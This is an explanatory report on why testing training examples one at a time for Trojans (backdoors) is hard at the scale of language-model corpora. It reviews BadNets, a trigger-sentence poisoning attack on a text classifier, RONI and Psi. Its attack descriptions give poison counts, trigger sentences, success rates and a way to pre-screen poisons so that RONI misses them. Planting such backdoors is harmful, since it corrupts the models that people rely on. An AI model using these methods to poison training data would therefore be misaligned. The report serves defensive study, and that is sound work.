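# Testing training examples one by one for Trojans: why it is hard to do on very large datasets

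## Trojans in training data and the idea of testing each example

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, word or feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a Trojan by tampering with the training data so that a small number of examples pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. The model then learns this pairing through ordinary training. In *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020), Liu, Mondal and colleagues called this the most common way of giving a neural network a Trojan.

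People who assemble training data can try to find tampered examples before they do harm. Some defences use a per-example test, which measures each example's effect on the model separately and discards the examples whose effect looks harmful. This is easy enough to do with a few thousand examples. But current language models are trained on billions of documents, and it is much less clear that anyone could run such a test on that many, or learn much from the result.

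### How a few examples plant a Trojan

The best-known image example is *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a detector for US traffic signs using a dataset of 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. After training on the enlarged dataset, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, though accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% while accuracy on warning signs rose. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a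 speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker in *BadNets* has more power than someone who only supplies data. Gu and colleagues assumed that a user outsources training to a dishonest company, which can change the training settings as well as the examples. In some of their experiments on handwritten digits, they had to change the settings too.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, considered a more limited attacker, who can manipulate some of the training data and nothing else. They trained a small recurrent neural network on 10,000 film reviews to tell positive from negative. To poison the data, they picked negative reviews at random, inserted an innocuous trigger sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at a random position in each, and changed the label to positive. With 100 such reviews in the training set and a fifteen-word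 version of the trigger sentence, the model classified 95.47% of negative reviews containing the trigger as positive. With the five-word version, the rate was 81.96% for 100 poisoned reviews and 96.76% for 200. Accuracy on 10,000 unmodified test reviews was 84.37% with the fifteen-word Trojan and 84.50% without poisoning.

A model can learn a Trojan with little effect on its ordinary work. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors over the whole dataset, where ninety-nine reviews in a hundred are still labeled correctly and hardly any of those contain the trigger. The poisoned reviews are negative in everything except their label, so only the inserted sentence could account for the label. The clean and poisoned reviews therefore barely conflict, and a network with enough capacity can fit both. Gu and colleagues saw evidence of this in one of their traffic-sign networks, where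 three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the image, while the other neurons behaved as before. The usual check on a new model, its accuracy on held-out clean data, will not reveal the Trojan because nothing in that data sets it off.

A poisoned example is any training example that an attacker has added or altered. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is their share of the dataset. In the film-review case, these are 100 and 1%. A poisoned example can have a correct label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the labels. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but a person who checked every label by hand would find no errors.

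### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

Data poisoning can have aims other than planting a Trojan. The earliest attacks on spam filters tried to make the filter useless. In one attack NIST describes, the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block real messages. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it deprives the owner of a working model. NIST distinguishes it from backdoor poisoning and from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and is usually studied without a trigger.

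This distinction matters for detection. NIST points out that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because the attack is meant to cause a large drop in performance, so measuring accuracy can reveal it. A Trojan attacker wants accuracy to stay the same, and in Dai and Chen's experiments it barely changed.

### Where a defender can look

A defender can search for a Trojan in the training data, in the trained model, or in the inputs the model receives in use.

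Much of the recent work on Trojans has focused on finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a programme begun in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme concentrated on trained models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. The teams developed two main approaches: looking for statistical anomalies in the model's weights, and working backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger that would activate the Trojan. Searching a corpus for poisoned examples was outside the programme's initial scope, apart from some limited exploration.

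Run-time defences inspect each input as it arrives. STRIP, which Reese and colleagues describe in their literature review, superimposes other inputs on the suspect input and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. It assumes that a trigger overrides an image's natural features, so the prediction stays the same even when the rest of the image is jumbled.

Testing each example for Trojans is a way of searching the training data, so it requires access to that data, which many users of third-party models lack. A developer who has the data can delete the poisoned examples before training, which leaves no Trojan to remove later. This is a considerable advantage because Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a Trojan from a finished model, without damaging its normal performance, as an unsolved problem.

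### What a per-example test consists of

Every per-example test takes a training example, measures some effect of that example on the model, compares the effect with a threshold, and decides whether to keep the example. The most direct effect to measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's behaviour when it trains without the example. If D is the dataset, z the example and m a number that describes how a model behaves, then

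effect of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z).

If m is accuracy, a harmful example has a negative effect, and the defender discards z if its effect falls below the threshold. Other tests replace the subtraction with a calculation that takes less compute, or measure something else about z, but they still give each example one number and compare it with a threshold.

Much depends on m. To compute accuracy, the defender needs examples that are free of poison. A trusted set is a collection of examples that the defender knows to be clean and uses as a reference, such as a few hundred items that someone has checked by hand or obtained from a source the attacker could not reach. Not every search of the training data needs one. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), a follow-up to the film-review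 attack, aims to find the poisoned reviews by locating the words of the trigger sentence, without trusted data or any knowledge of the trigger. A trusted set is also of limited use against Trojans. If it is clean, it contains no examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's output, so the model's accuracy on it gives almost no information about the Trojan.

Any such test misses some poisoned examples and flags some clean ones. The following counts are invented for illustration and are based on a training set with the same composition as Dai and Chen's, 10,000 reviews of which 100 are poisoned.

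| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, 90 of 189, or about 48%. So a test with a false positive rate of only 1% can still be wrong about more than half of the examples it flags. Unlike the other two rates, which each cover only one kind of example, precision depends on the poison fraction as well as on the test.

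A laxer threshold flags more of the poisoned reviews but also more of the clean ones. The two rates also aren't enough to tell whether the defence has worked. In the table, ten poisoned reviews remain after filtering, and they may or may not be enough to implant the Trojan. The smallest number of poisoned reviews that Dai and Chen tried was 50, which gave the five-word trigger a success rate of 57.52%.

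### The claim about scalability and precision

Liu and colleagues discuss two tests of this kind in their 2020 survey. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) drops an example if training on it lowers accuracy on held-out data. The probability of sufficiency (PS) test checks whether an example's label would be enough to make the model fail. Liu and colleagues contrast these tests, which evaluate single data points, with a method that evaluates groups of points together. They write that testing points individually "sacrifices scalability for precision".

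"Precision" in that phrase means that the test can judge a single data point, whereas a group method judges a batch. This differs from the statistical precision in the table above, because a test may examine every example separately and still flag mostly clean ones. Read literally, the survey's remark means only that per-example tests are finer-grained, and does not establish how often their verdicts are right. From here on, "precision" has only its statistical meaning.

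In this report, a test's effectiveness means how many of the poisoned examples it catches and at what rate of false alarms. Its scalability means how the computation it needs and the errors it makes change as the dataset grows. Scalability includes errors because a test could run fast enough to check a billion documents and still be useless at that size, either because the effect of one document is too small to measure or because false alarms far outnumber the poisoned examples it finds.

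### How large the datasets are

The per-example tests of the 2000s dealt with spam filters trained on thousands of emails, and the two attacks above used datasets of roughly that size. Language-model corpora are far larger. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of widely used training corpora, gives document counts for Wikipedia and for two filtered collections of web pages, C4 and RefinedWeb. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open language model that gets much of its English training text from TxT360-CC, a web collection.

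| Dataset | Number of examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US traffic signs | 8,612 images | Gu and colleagues |
| Film reviews (training half) | 10,000 reviews | Dai and Chen |
| Wikipedia | 6.4 million documents | *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* |
| C4 | 365 million documents | *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million documents | *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* |
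| FineWeb2 | 5 billion documents | Penedo and colleagues |
| TxT360-CC | 6.4 billion documents | *K2-V2* |

TxT360-CC has 640,000 times as many documents as the film-review training set. Most of these corpora derive from Common Crawl, an even larger public archive of the web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The upper figure is as many pages as FineWeb2 has documents.

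Developers more often measure their data in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives the usual range as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens per model. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb2 at roughly 3 trillion tokens, which works out to about 600 per document.

It is not obvious what should count as one example in a text corpus. A photograph of a stop sign or a film review is a natural unit, but a training corpus can be divided in many ways. The release of BookCorpus in the 2026 audit is a collection of novels, yet it has 74 million "documents" averaging about 17 tokens each, so a document is roughly a sentence. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose main training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, which the model reads in windows of up to 8,192 tokens. If each full window counted as one example, the mix would contain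 about 720 million examples. A defender can run fewer tests by choosing larger units, but each verdict then covers more clean text along with any poison.

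## Reject on Negative Impact: measuring the harm an example does

The unit to test is easy to choose for a spam filter, because each email is one example. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a way to decide which emails a filter should learn from. The paper used SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from spam and legitimate emails and labels each new message "spam", "legitimate" or "unsure".

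### Two attacks on a spam filter

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker can add emails to the training set, but only ones labeled as spam. In a dictionary attack, each of these emails contains a huge list of words, so the filter learns to treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. One version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early internet discussion system. When such emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

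A focused attack aims to block only one message, which the attacker knows something about. For example, a company that wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and employees. A filter trained on that spam is more likely to classify the bid as spam.

Neither attack plants a Trojan, since the attacker never adds a trigger to a later input. But the focused attack resembles a Trojan in that most of its harm falls on an input the defender doesn't yet have.

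### The 2008 procedure

To test a candidate email Q, Nelson and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the available mail as a training set, T, and 50 more as a validation set, V.
2. Train one filter on T and another on T plus Q.
3. Classify the messages in V with both filters and count how many more errors the second one makes.
4. Do this for five independent draws of T and V, and average the results.
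5. Leave Q out of the real training set if the average harm is large.

The experiment used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Adding a dictionary email to the training set reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4 on average. A threshold between these figures rejects every attack email and none of the ordinary spam.

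This is a clean separation, but the experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary. Half of the validation messages were spam, so the losses are out of about 25 legitimate messages. Even a harmless spam email could therefore make the filter misclassify more than a sixth of them. Finding no false alarms among 120 messages is also consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 2.5%. That rate would matter little for one person's inbox, but it would mean wrongly rejecting about 25 million of a billion harmless documents.

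### Why 20 messages are enough for SpamBayes

SpamBayes learns by counting words. If a training set has S spam emails and H legitimate ones, and a word w appears in s of the spam emails and h of the legitimate ones, then the raw score of w is

score(w) = H·s / (H·s + S·h).

A score of 0 means the word has appeared only in legitimate mail, and a score of 1 means it has appeared only in spam. SpamBayes then moves each score towards a default value, more strongly for words it has seen in few emails, and combines the scores of the words in a message that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail.

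Adding one email changes a word's raw score much more in a small training set than in a large one. For example, if a training set has ten spam and ten legitimate emails, and "meeting" appears in two of the legitimate emails and none of the spam, the word's raw score is 0. If the defender adds one spam email containing the word, the score rises to 10 / (10 + 11 × 2), or about 0.31. In an inbox of 10,000 messages with the same proportions, the word would appear in 1,000 of the 5,000 legitimate emails, and the same addition would raise its score from 0 to about 0.001.

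The magnification is strongest for words that none of the 20 messages contain. Such a word has only the default score before the test, and a single spam email containing it gives it a raw score of 1. A dictionary email does this to tens of thousands of words at once, which is why it stands out clearly. Because the filter's scores for different words don't affect one another, a filter trained on 20 messages works in the same way as the full one, but more crudely.

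### A calibrated threshold

The 2008 procedure does not specify how much harm an example must do to be rejected. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, used some of the initial training messages to set a threshold. They held these messages out as a calibration set, measured the impact of each one as they would a candidate's, and set the threshold three standard deviations below the median of these impacts. They also measured accuracy on spam and on legitimate mail separately, and rejected a candidate if it reduced either too much.

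The inboxes held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The calibration set had 25 spam and 25 legitimate messages, and the filters trained on samples of 100 messages and classified 100 more. RONI again rejected every dictionary email, and each had an impact more than five standard deviations from the median. In inboxes where 1% of the messages came from the Usenet dictionary attack, RONI raised the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 47% to 95%.

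This time RONI raised false alarms, rejecting 2.8% of ordinary legitimate emails and 3.1% of ordinary spam. If the impacts followed a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would reject well under 1%, so a minority of ordinary emails seem to do unusual harm in a small training set. With no attack, removing the rejected emails lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues also warned that RONI might slow a filter's learning, because the first examples of a new type of spam can look harmful when they differ from all earlier spam.

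### Focused attacks get through

Nelson and colleagues found that RONI couldn't tell focused attack emails from ordinary ones. They explained that a dictionary email affects many kinds of message, including those in the validation set, but a focused attack affects one future email that the validation set may not resemble.

The later experiment supports this explanation. Barreno and colleagues varied the share of the target email's words that the attacker guessed correctly. RONI removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. They attribute the increase to the fact that an attack email with more of the target's words also shares more words with other messages, including the validation messages. The table gives the percentage of target emails that the filter correctly classified as legitimate after the attack.

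| Share of target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Even at its most helpful, RONI saved about a fifth of the targets. The attack emails it missed were enough to do the job.

### Two versions of RONI with very different costs

Whether RONI scales depends on how much data each filter trains on. In the 2008 procedure, testing a candidate takes at most ten trainings, each on 20 or 21 messages, and ten rounds of classifying 50 messages. Each candidate needs the same amount of computation whether it comes from an inbox of a thousand emails or a corpus of a billion documents, so the total grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

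But one can also take RONI to mean a leave-one-out test that measures accuracy, in which the defender retrains the full model once for every example. As the dataset grows, the defender has to train more times, and each training takes longer.

Readers of the 2010 paper can easily arrive at this second version. In their general description, Barreno and colleagues mention training on "a base training set" but do not say how large it should be. They also report that RONI increased training time by two orders of magnitude because they "trained a full classifier several times for each message in the training set". In the experiment, however, they trained each of those classifiers on about 100 messages.

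*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), a study of poisoning attacks on four kinds of classifier, calls RONI computationally inefficient because the number of classifiers to train grows linearly with the training set. This is true of both full retraining and the procedure Nelson and colleagues published, but it is a much stronger objection to full retraining. Training a word-counting program on 20 emails a billion times is a large but conceivable job, while training a large language model a billion times isn't feasible.

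### Small samples and neural networks

Keeping RONI's tiny samples would limit the computation needed for a neural network, but a network trained on 20 examples has barely begun to learn its task. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* includes a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, so a sample of 20 would give it two images per class. That network reached an accuracy of 78% with 50,000 images to learn from and 25 passes through its training data.

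A word-counting filter can learn from 20 emails because each word count is informative by itself. A network has to learn features, such as edges, shapes or phrases, from many examples, and its weights all change together. With only 20 examples, it would mostly memorise them and be inaccurate on other images. The result would also depend on the random initial weights and the order of the examples, so a difference between two such networks might have little to do with the candidate example. The defender could average over many runs to reduce this noise, but would still only be measuring the candidate's effect on an inaccurate model.

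Training on larger samples makes the model more realistic but makes the effect of a single example harder to detect. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* used its own variant of RONI and found that the samples had to be small for individual examples to have a significant effect on the classifiers. SpamBayes works tolerably at some sample sizes where one email still makes a visible difference, but there may be no such sizes for a large network.

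Measuring harm is even harder with a Trojan, because when one poisoned review is added to a sample of 20 reviews, the trigger appears only once. Dai and Chen's Trojan was only partly reliable even with 50 poisoned reviews, so a single one would probably not give the small network a working Trojan to detect.

### Why a test based on accuracy misses Trojans

Even if the defender could retrain the full model for every example, RONI would still miss the harm, because nothing in the clean validation data activates the Trojan.

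*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which develops a statistical theory of backdoor attacks, treats unchanged behaviour on clean examples as part of the attacker's goal. Dai and Chen's attack nearly achieved this. With 100 poisoned reviews in the training data, their model made only 13 more errors on the 10,000 clean test reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RONI would have to detect the effect of just one of those poisoned reviews.

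When poisoning does lower clean accuracy, the reason may have nothing to do with the trigger. *Training with More Confidence* (2022), which proposes a way to suppress Trojans during training, reports that accuracy on clean data falls as the poisoning rate rises, and attributes the drop to having fewer clean examples to learn from. If so, replacing a clean example with a poisoned one lowers accuracy about as much as removing the clean example would, and the drop doesn't help the defender detect a Trojan.

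Liu and colleagues' survey describes Trojans both as degrading the network and as leaving it almost unaffected. Both descriptions can be true if the network performs worse only on inputs with the trigger. But RONI could detect only a drop in performance on clean inputs, so the first description makes the test look more suitable than it is.

The spam experiments didn't include a Trojan, and the closest evidence is from the focused attack. RONI caught more of the attack emails when they shared more words with ordinary mail. A trigger that is rare in ordinary data would share very little with the validation set, which suggests that RONI's detection rate for Trojans would be at the low end of what it was for the focused attack.

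RONI could still catch some poisoned examples because of their wrong labels. Dai and Chen's poisoned reviews are negative reviews labelled positive, and a wrong label can reduce accuracy regardless of the trigger, especially in a small training set. A defender might therefore remove a few of them as bad data. But the same test would remove honest labelling mistakes just as readily, and it would miss a clean-label attack.

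An attacker who knows about RONI can also run it. The attack in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* measures the negative impact of each poisoned example in advance and discards those that would stand out.

### Validating class by class

A defender could respond by measuring accuracy in more detail. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, argue for a separate check on each class because an attack on one or two classes may barely change the overall error. They attacked a classifier of handwritten digits to make it confuse sixes with nines. The error rate on those two digits rose from 12% to 25%, while the error rate over all ten digits changed much less.

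A Trojan can lower accuracy on clean examples of one class without the average showing it, as happened with speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. A defender can check for this without knowing the trigger, but needs correctly labelled examples of every class. However, the altered images caused this fall jointly, and a Trojan can succeed without causing one. Barreno and colleagues already measured spam and legitimate mail separately, and their test still missed most of the emails used in focused attacks.

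The defence that Collinge and colleagues tested is inspired by RONI but doesn't measure an example's effect. Their classifier learns from a stream of examples and skips any whose label it currently gives a probability below 10%. This completely cancelled the attack on sixes and nines. It might also reject many of Dai and Chen's poisoned reviews if the model had learned from clean reviews first. But it relies on labels looking wrong, so it has the same weakness against clean-label attacks. And once a model has learned the Trojan, it gives the attacker's label for a triggered input a high probability, so the defence no longer rejects the example.

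### Validating on inputs with the trigger

Putting triggered inputs into the validation set would be more direct, because training on a poisoned example would then worsen the model's measured performance. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes a similar test, target-aware RONI, for attacks that try to make a model misclassify one chosen input.

The defender starts with a target input and its correct label. The procedure draws several small training sets, all of which produce classifiers that label the target correctly. To test a candidate example, it adds the example to each set, retrains, and measures the fraction of new classifiers that get the target wrong. If the fraction exceeds a threshold, it rejects the candidate. It then repeats the search over the remaining examples with lower and lower thresholds, so that the most harmful examples are removed first. The test can miss examples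 that cause an error only in combination, because it adds them one at a time.

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out the main limitation, which is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to misclassify. For a Trojan, the defender needs an input containing the trigger and the correct output for it. Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless, because even a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, and a trigger can also be a visual pattern or a feature of style. A defender could try to reconstruct the trigger from a trained model, as the teams in the IARPA programme did, but this requires a model that already has the Trojan.

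A defender who knows the trigger hardly needs RONI. If the trigger is the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", a text search will find every training review that contains it. The search takes one pass over the data and doesn't require training a model.

Target-aware RONI is more useful after a deployed model has made a strange mistake. The model's owner may suspect a Trojan but not know which part of the input triggered it. With only that input and its correct label, the owner can use the test to look for the training examples that make the mistake more likely.

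## Probability of sufficiency: asking whether an example could cause a failure

The probability of sufficiency (PS) test, like target-aware RONI, starts from a mistake that someone has already seen. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for helping a programmer whose classifier gets a test input wrong because some training labels are wrong. The method scores each training example by how likely its label is to cause the failure, and the programmer then checks the highest-scoring examples by hand.

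### Why changing one label is not enough

Chakarov and colleagues give the example of a classifier meant to tell vehicles from animals. A faulty script has labelled all five cars in the training set as animals, and the classifier mistakes a small car in the test set for an animal. If the programmer changes any one training label and retrains, the classifier still gets the test car wrong, because the other mislabelled cars are enough to cause the mistake. A leave-one-out test can fail for the same reason.

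Changing the labels of several cars at once would work, but the programmer doesn't know which examples to choose, and a training set of 1,000 examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

PS avoids this problem by using alternative versions of the dataset in which other labels differ too. In some of these versions, the failure depends on a single label. An example whose label is decisive in many of them gets a high score, even if changing its label in the actual dataset would make no difference.

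### The definition

The probability of sufficiency (PS) comes from Pearl's 1999 paper *Probabilities of causation*, which distinguishes it from the probability of necessity. If the cause is exposure to a chemical and the effect is a disease, the probability of necessity is the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. Courts usually want to know this probability, because the exposure and the illness have both happened. PS is the chance that a healthy person who was not exposed would have fallen ill if exposed. It considers only cases where the cause and the effect are both absent because, Pearl reasons, producing an effect means taking it from absent to present.

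Chakarov and colleagues apply this to training labels with the formula

PS(Y_i) = Pr(X_[Y_i ← y_i] = x | X ≠ x, Y_i ≠ y_i).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- y_i is the label that training example i actually has, either 1 or −1.
- Y_i is the label of example i in an alternative world. A world is one complete assignment of labels to the training set, and the inputs are the same in every world.
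- X is the outcome of training on a world's labels, and x is the outcome that actually occurred, which here is the failure.
- X_[Y_i ← y_i] is the outcome after restoring example i's actual label and leaving every other label in that world alone.
- The condition after the vertical bar limits the calculation to worlds where example i has the other label and the failure does not occur.
- Pr is a probability over worlds, so someone has to decide how likely each world is.

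The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that restoring an example's actual label would cause the failure, given that the example has a different label and the failure is absent.

PS is hard to measure for diseases because nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed. Tian and Pearl (2013) explain in *Probabilities of Causation* that data on how often exposure and illness occur together cannot determine PS without further assumptions. But a programmer can train the same classifier with either label, so for training data the obstacle is the amount of computation.

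### A worked example with five votes

Chakarov and colleagues illustrate PS with elections. If candidate A wins 56 votes to 45, no single voter decided the result, yet everyone who voted for A contributed to it. Votes can also contribute unequally. In a US presidential election, California has 55 electoral votes and Wyoming has 3, so California would decide the outcome in more of the alternative worlds.

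In a smaller election, five people vote on a motion, one with weight 3 and the other four with weight 1 each. The motion passes if the weight in favour exceeds the weight against. All five vote in favour, so it passes by 7 to 0. No voter could have stopped it alone, since it would still have passed by 4 to 3 if the voter with weight 3 had switched.

The votes stand for training labels, and the motion passing stands for the model failing. If all 32 combinations of votes are equally likely, the counts are as follows.

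| | Heavy vote | One light vote |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds where this vote is against | 16 | 16 |
| Of these, worlds where the motion is defeated | 15 | 9 |
| Of these, worlds where switching this vote makes it pass | 14 | 2 |
| PS | 14/15, or about 0.93 | 2/9, or about 0.22 |

With the heavy vote against, the motion passes only if all four light votes are in favour, so it is defeated in 15 worlds. If the heavy vote switches, the motion still fails in the one world where all four light votes are against, but passes in the other 14.

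When a light vote is against the motion, the other four votes can combine in 16 ways. The motion is defeated in all eight combinations where the heavy vote is against. Where the heavy vote is in favour, it is defeated only if the other three light votes are against. That makes nine defeats. Switching the light vote reverses two of them: the one where the heavy vote is against and the other three light votes are in favour, and the one where the heavy vote is in favour and the other three are against.

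Pearl also derives a shortcut, which holds if the cause is independent of everything else that affects the outcome and never prevents the effect. If p is the chance of the effect when the cause is present and q is the chance when it is absent, then

PS = (p − q) / (1 − q).

The motion passes in 15 of 16 worlds when the heavy vote is in favour and in 1 of 16 when it is against, so PS is (14/16) / (15/16), or 14/15 again. For a light vote, the chances are 9/16 and 7/16, so PS is 2/9. The shortcut shows that PS is close to zero for any label that hardly changes the chance of the failure, unless the failure is almost certain anyway.

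### How Psi estimates PS

Chakarov and colleagues built a tool called Psi that works with two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results, which puts one flat boundary between the two classes. Boosted decision trees add up the scores from many small trees of yes-or-no questions about the input.

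The direct way to estimate PS for example i is to follow its definition:

1. Draw an alternative set of labels for the whole training set.
2. Discard this world if example i still has its actual label.
3. Train a classifier on the alternative labels.
4. Discard the world if the classifier still makes the mistake.
5. Restore example i's actual label and leave the other labels as they are.
6. Train again and record whether the mistake comes back.
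7. Repeat this for many worlds. The share of the remaining worlds in which the mistake comes back is the estimate of PS.

This would take up to two trainings for each world, and many worlds for each example. Psi makes three changes to reduce the work.

Chakarov and colleagues assume that only a few labels are wrong, so they start with a probability distribution that strongly favours worlds whose labels are close to the given ones. This is sensible for occasional mistakes, but less suitable when many poisoned examples jointly cause a failure, because changing a few of their labels may not make the failure go away.

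Psi also uses the same worlds for every example. For each world, it draws a set of labels, checks whether the mistake has disappeared, and then restores each changed label in turn to see whether the mistake returns. Examples whose labels didn't change in that world need no further work.

In the published version of this shortcut, an example whose label is unchanged in a world scores zero for that world, whereas the original procedure discards the world. Chakarov and colleagues describe the two versions as equivalent, but strictly speaking the faster one estimates what Pearl calls the probability of enablement. This is the chance, across all worlds without the failure, that restoring the label would cause it, and it counts worlds where the label never changed. In the voting example, the motion is defeated in 16 of the 32 worlds, so the scores become 14/16 for the heavy vote and 2/16 for a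 light one. The order is the same, but a threshold chosen for one quantity would not suit the other.

The last change replaces retraining with an approximation. Logistic regression learns by adjusting its weights in many steps. Psi trains the real classifier once, records the weights just before the final step, and assumes that different labels would have changed only that step. The classifier's score for the misclassified input is then

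score = b + c₁Y₁ + c₂Y₂ + … + c_N Y_N,

where N is the number of training examples and b and the c's are constants from the recorded run. The predicted class depends only on whether the score is above or below zero. This is a weighted vote, as in the example above, with a fixed head start of b. Each training label's weight depends partly on how closely the features of its example match those of the misclassified input. To find out what the classifier would do in another world, Psi only has to add up the votes.

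For decision trees, Psi assumes that the questions stay the same and only the scores at the ends of the branches change. A training example's label then affects the misclassified input only if the two reach the same end point in at least one tree.

Both approximations depend on the classifier being robust, meaning that changing a few labels hardly alters the rest of training. Neural networks would need their own approximation, such as one based on gradients, which Chakarov and colleagues left to future work.

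### What Psi found

Chakarov and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training labels in four datasets and used Psi to explain the new mistakes that resulted. In a real set of film reviews, they chose a word that appeared in 10% of the reviews and labelled all of those reviews negative. In a real set of census records, they chose a demographic group that made up 10% of the population and labelled everyone in it as having a high income. In two datasets of artificial points, 2gauss and concentric, they flipped 10% of the labels at random.

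The table gives Psi's precision, the share of the examples it returned that had corrupted labels. Picking examples at random would give a precision of 10%.

| Dataset | Training points | Corruption | Precision, logistic regression | Precision, decision trees | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2,000 | Systematic | 58% | 100% | 24 minutes |
| Census income | 4,000 | Systematic | 70% | 100% | 58 minutes |
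| 2gauss | 1,000 | Random | 93% | 38% | 12 minutes |
| Concentric | 2,000 | Random | 11% | 18% | 14 minutes |

The paper's main text describes these percentages as precision, but a caption defines them as the share of the introduced errors that Psi identified. The comparison with random picking makes sense only for precision. The main text also gives 34% rather than 38% for decision trees on 2gauss.

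Psi did best when the corruption followed a pattern and the classifier was a set of decision trees. Chakarov and colleagues explain that in logistic regression every training point slightly shifts the boundary, while a tree's score for an input depends only on training points in the same region. With trees, fewer examples can therefore be responsible for a given mistake.

Random corruption was harder to trace unless the classes were easy to separate. On 2gauss, logistic regression misclassified only 1% of validation points before the corruption, so wrong labels stood out. On concentric, it already misclassified 47%, and the corruption raised this to just 49%. This left few new failures to investigate, and Psi's precision was barely better than chance.

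Flipping the labels that Psi returned partly reversed the effect of the corruption. For decision trees on film reviews, the corruption raised the validation error from 18% to 26%, and the flips lowered it to 21%. Every label Psi returned in this case was corrupted, so the remaining increase in error suggests that Psi missed other corrupted labels.

Having more than one failure helped. When Chakarov and colleagues added 18 misclassified reviews to the evidence, the precision of logistic regression rose from 45% to 54%. They also looked for a threshold by flipping labels in order of their scores, highest first. The validation error fell until the scores reached about 0.28, and flipping labels with lower scores raised it. They suggest that users could choose a threshold by plotting this curve for their own data. For a Trojan, though, the validation data would have to include inputs with the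 trigger.

The experiments ran on a single computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Chakarov and colleagues note that they studied thousands of points while industrial systems have millions, and that the method needs more work to run at that scale.

### The failure has to come first

Chakarov and colleagues designed Psi for honest mistakes in data collection, but their film-review experiment resembles a Trojan. They paired a word with the label "negative", much as Dai and Chen paired a trigger sentence with the label "positive". Psi found the corrupted reviews, which is some reason to think it could also trace a Trojan's training examples.

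The important difference is how often the word or trigger sentence occurs. The word appears in a tenth of all reviews, including ordinary test reviews, so the corruption raised the validation error of logistic regression from 14% to 24%. This gave the programmer plenty of failures to give to Psi. Dai and Chen's trigger sentence almost never occurs in ordinary reviews, so their Trojan would produce hardly any failures.

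Like target-aware RONI, PS can be used against a Trojan only if the defender has seen the model get at least one triggered input wrong. If the defender gives Psi ordinary mistakes instead, it will rank the labels that contribute to those mistakes, and the poisoned examples may contribute little to them. PS can therefore help investigate a known failure, but it can't serve as a general filter for new training data.

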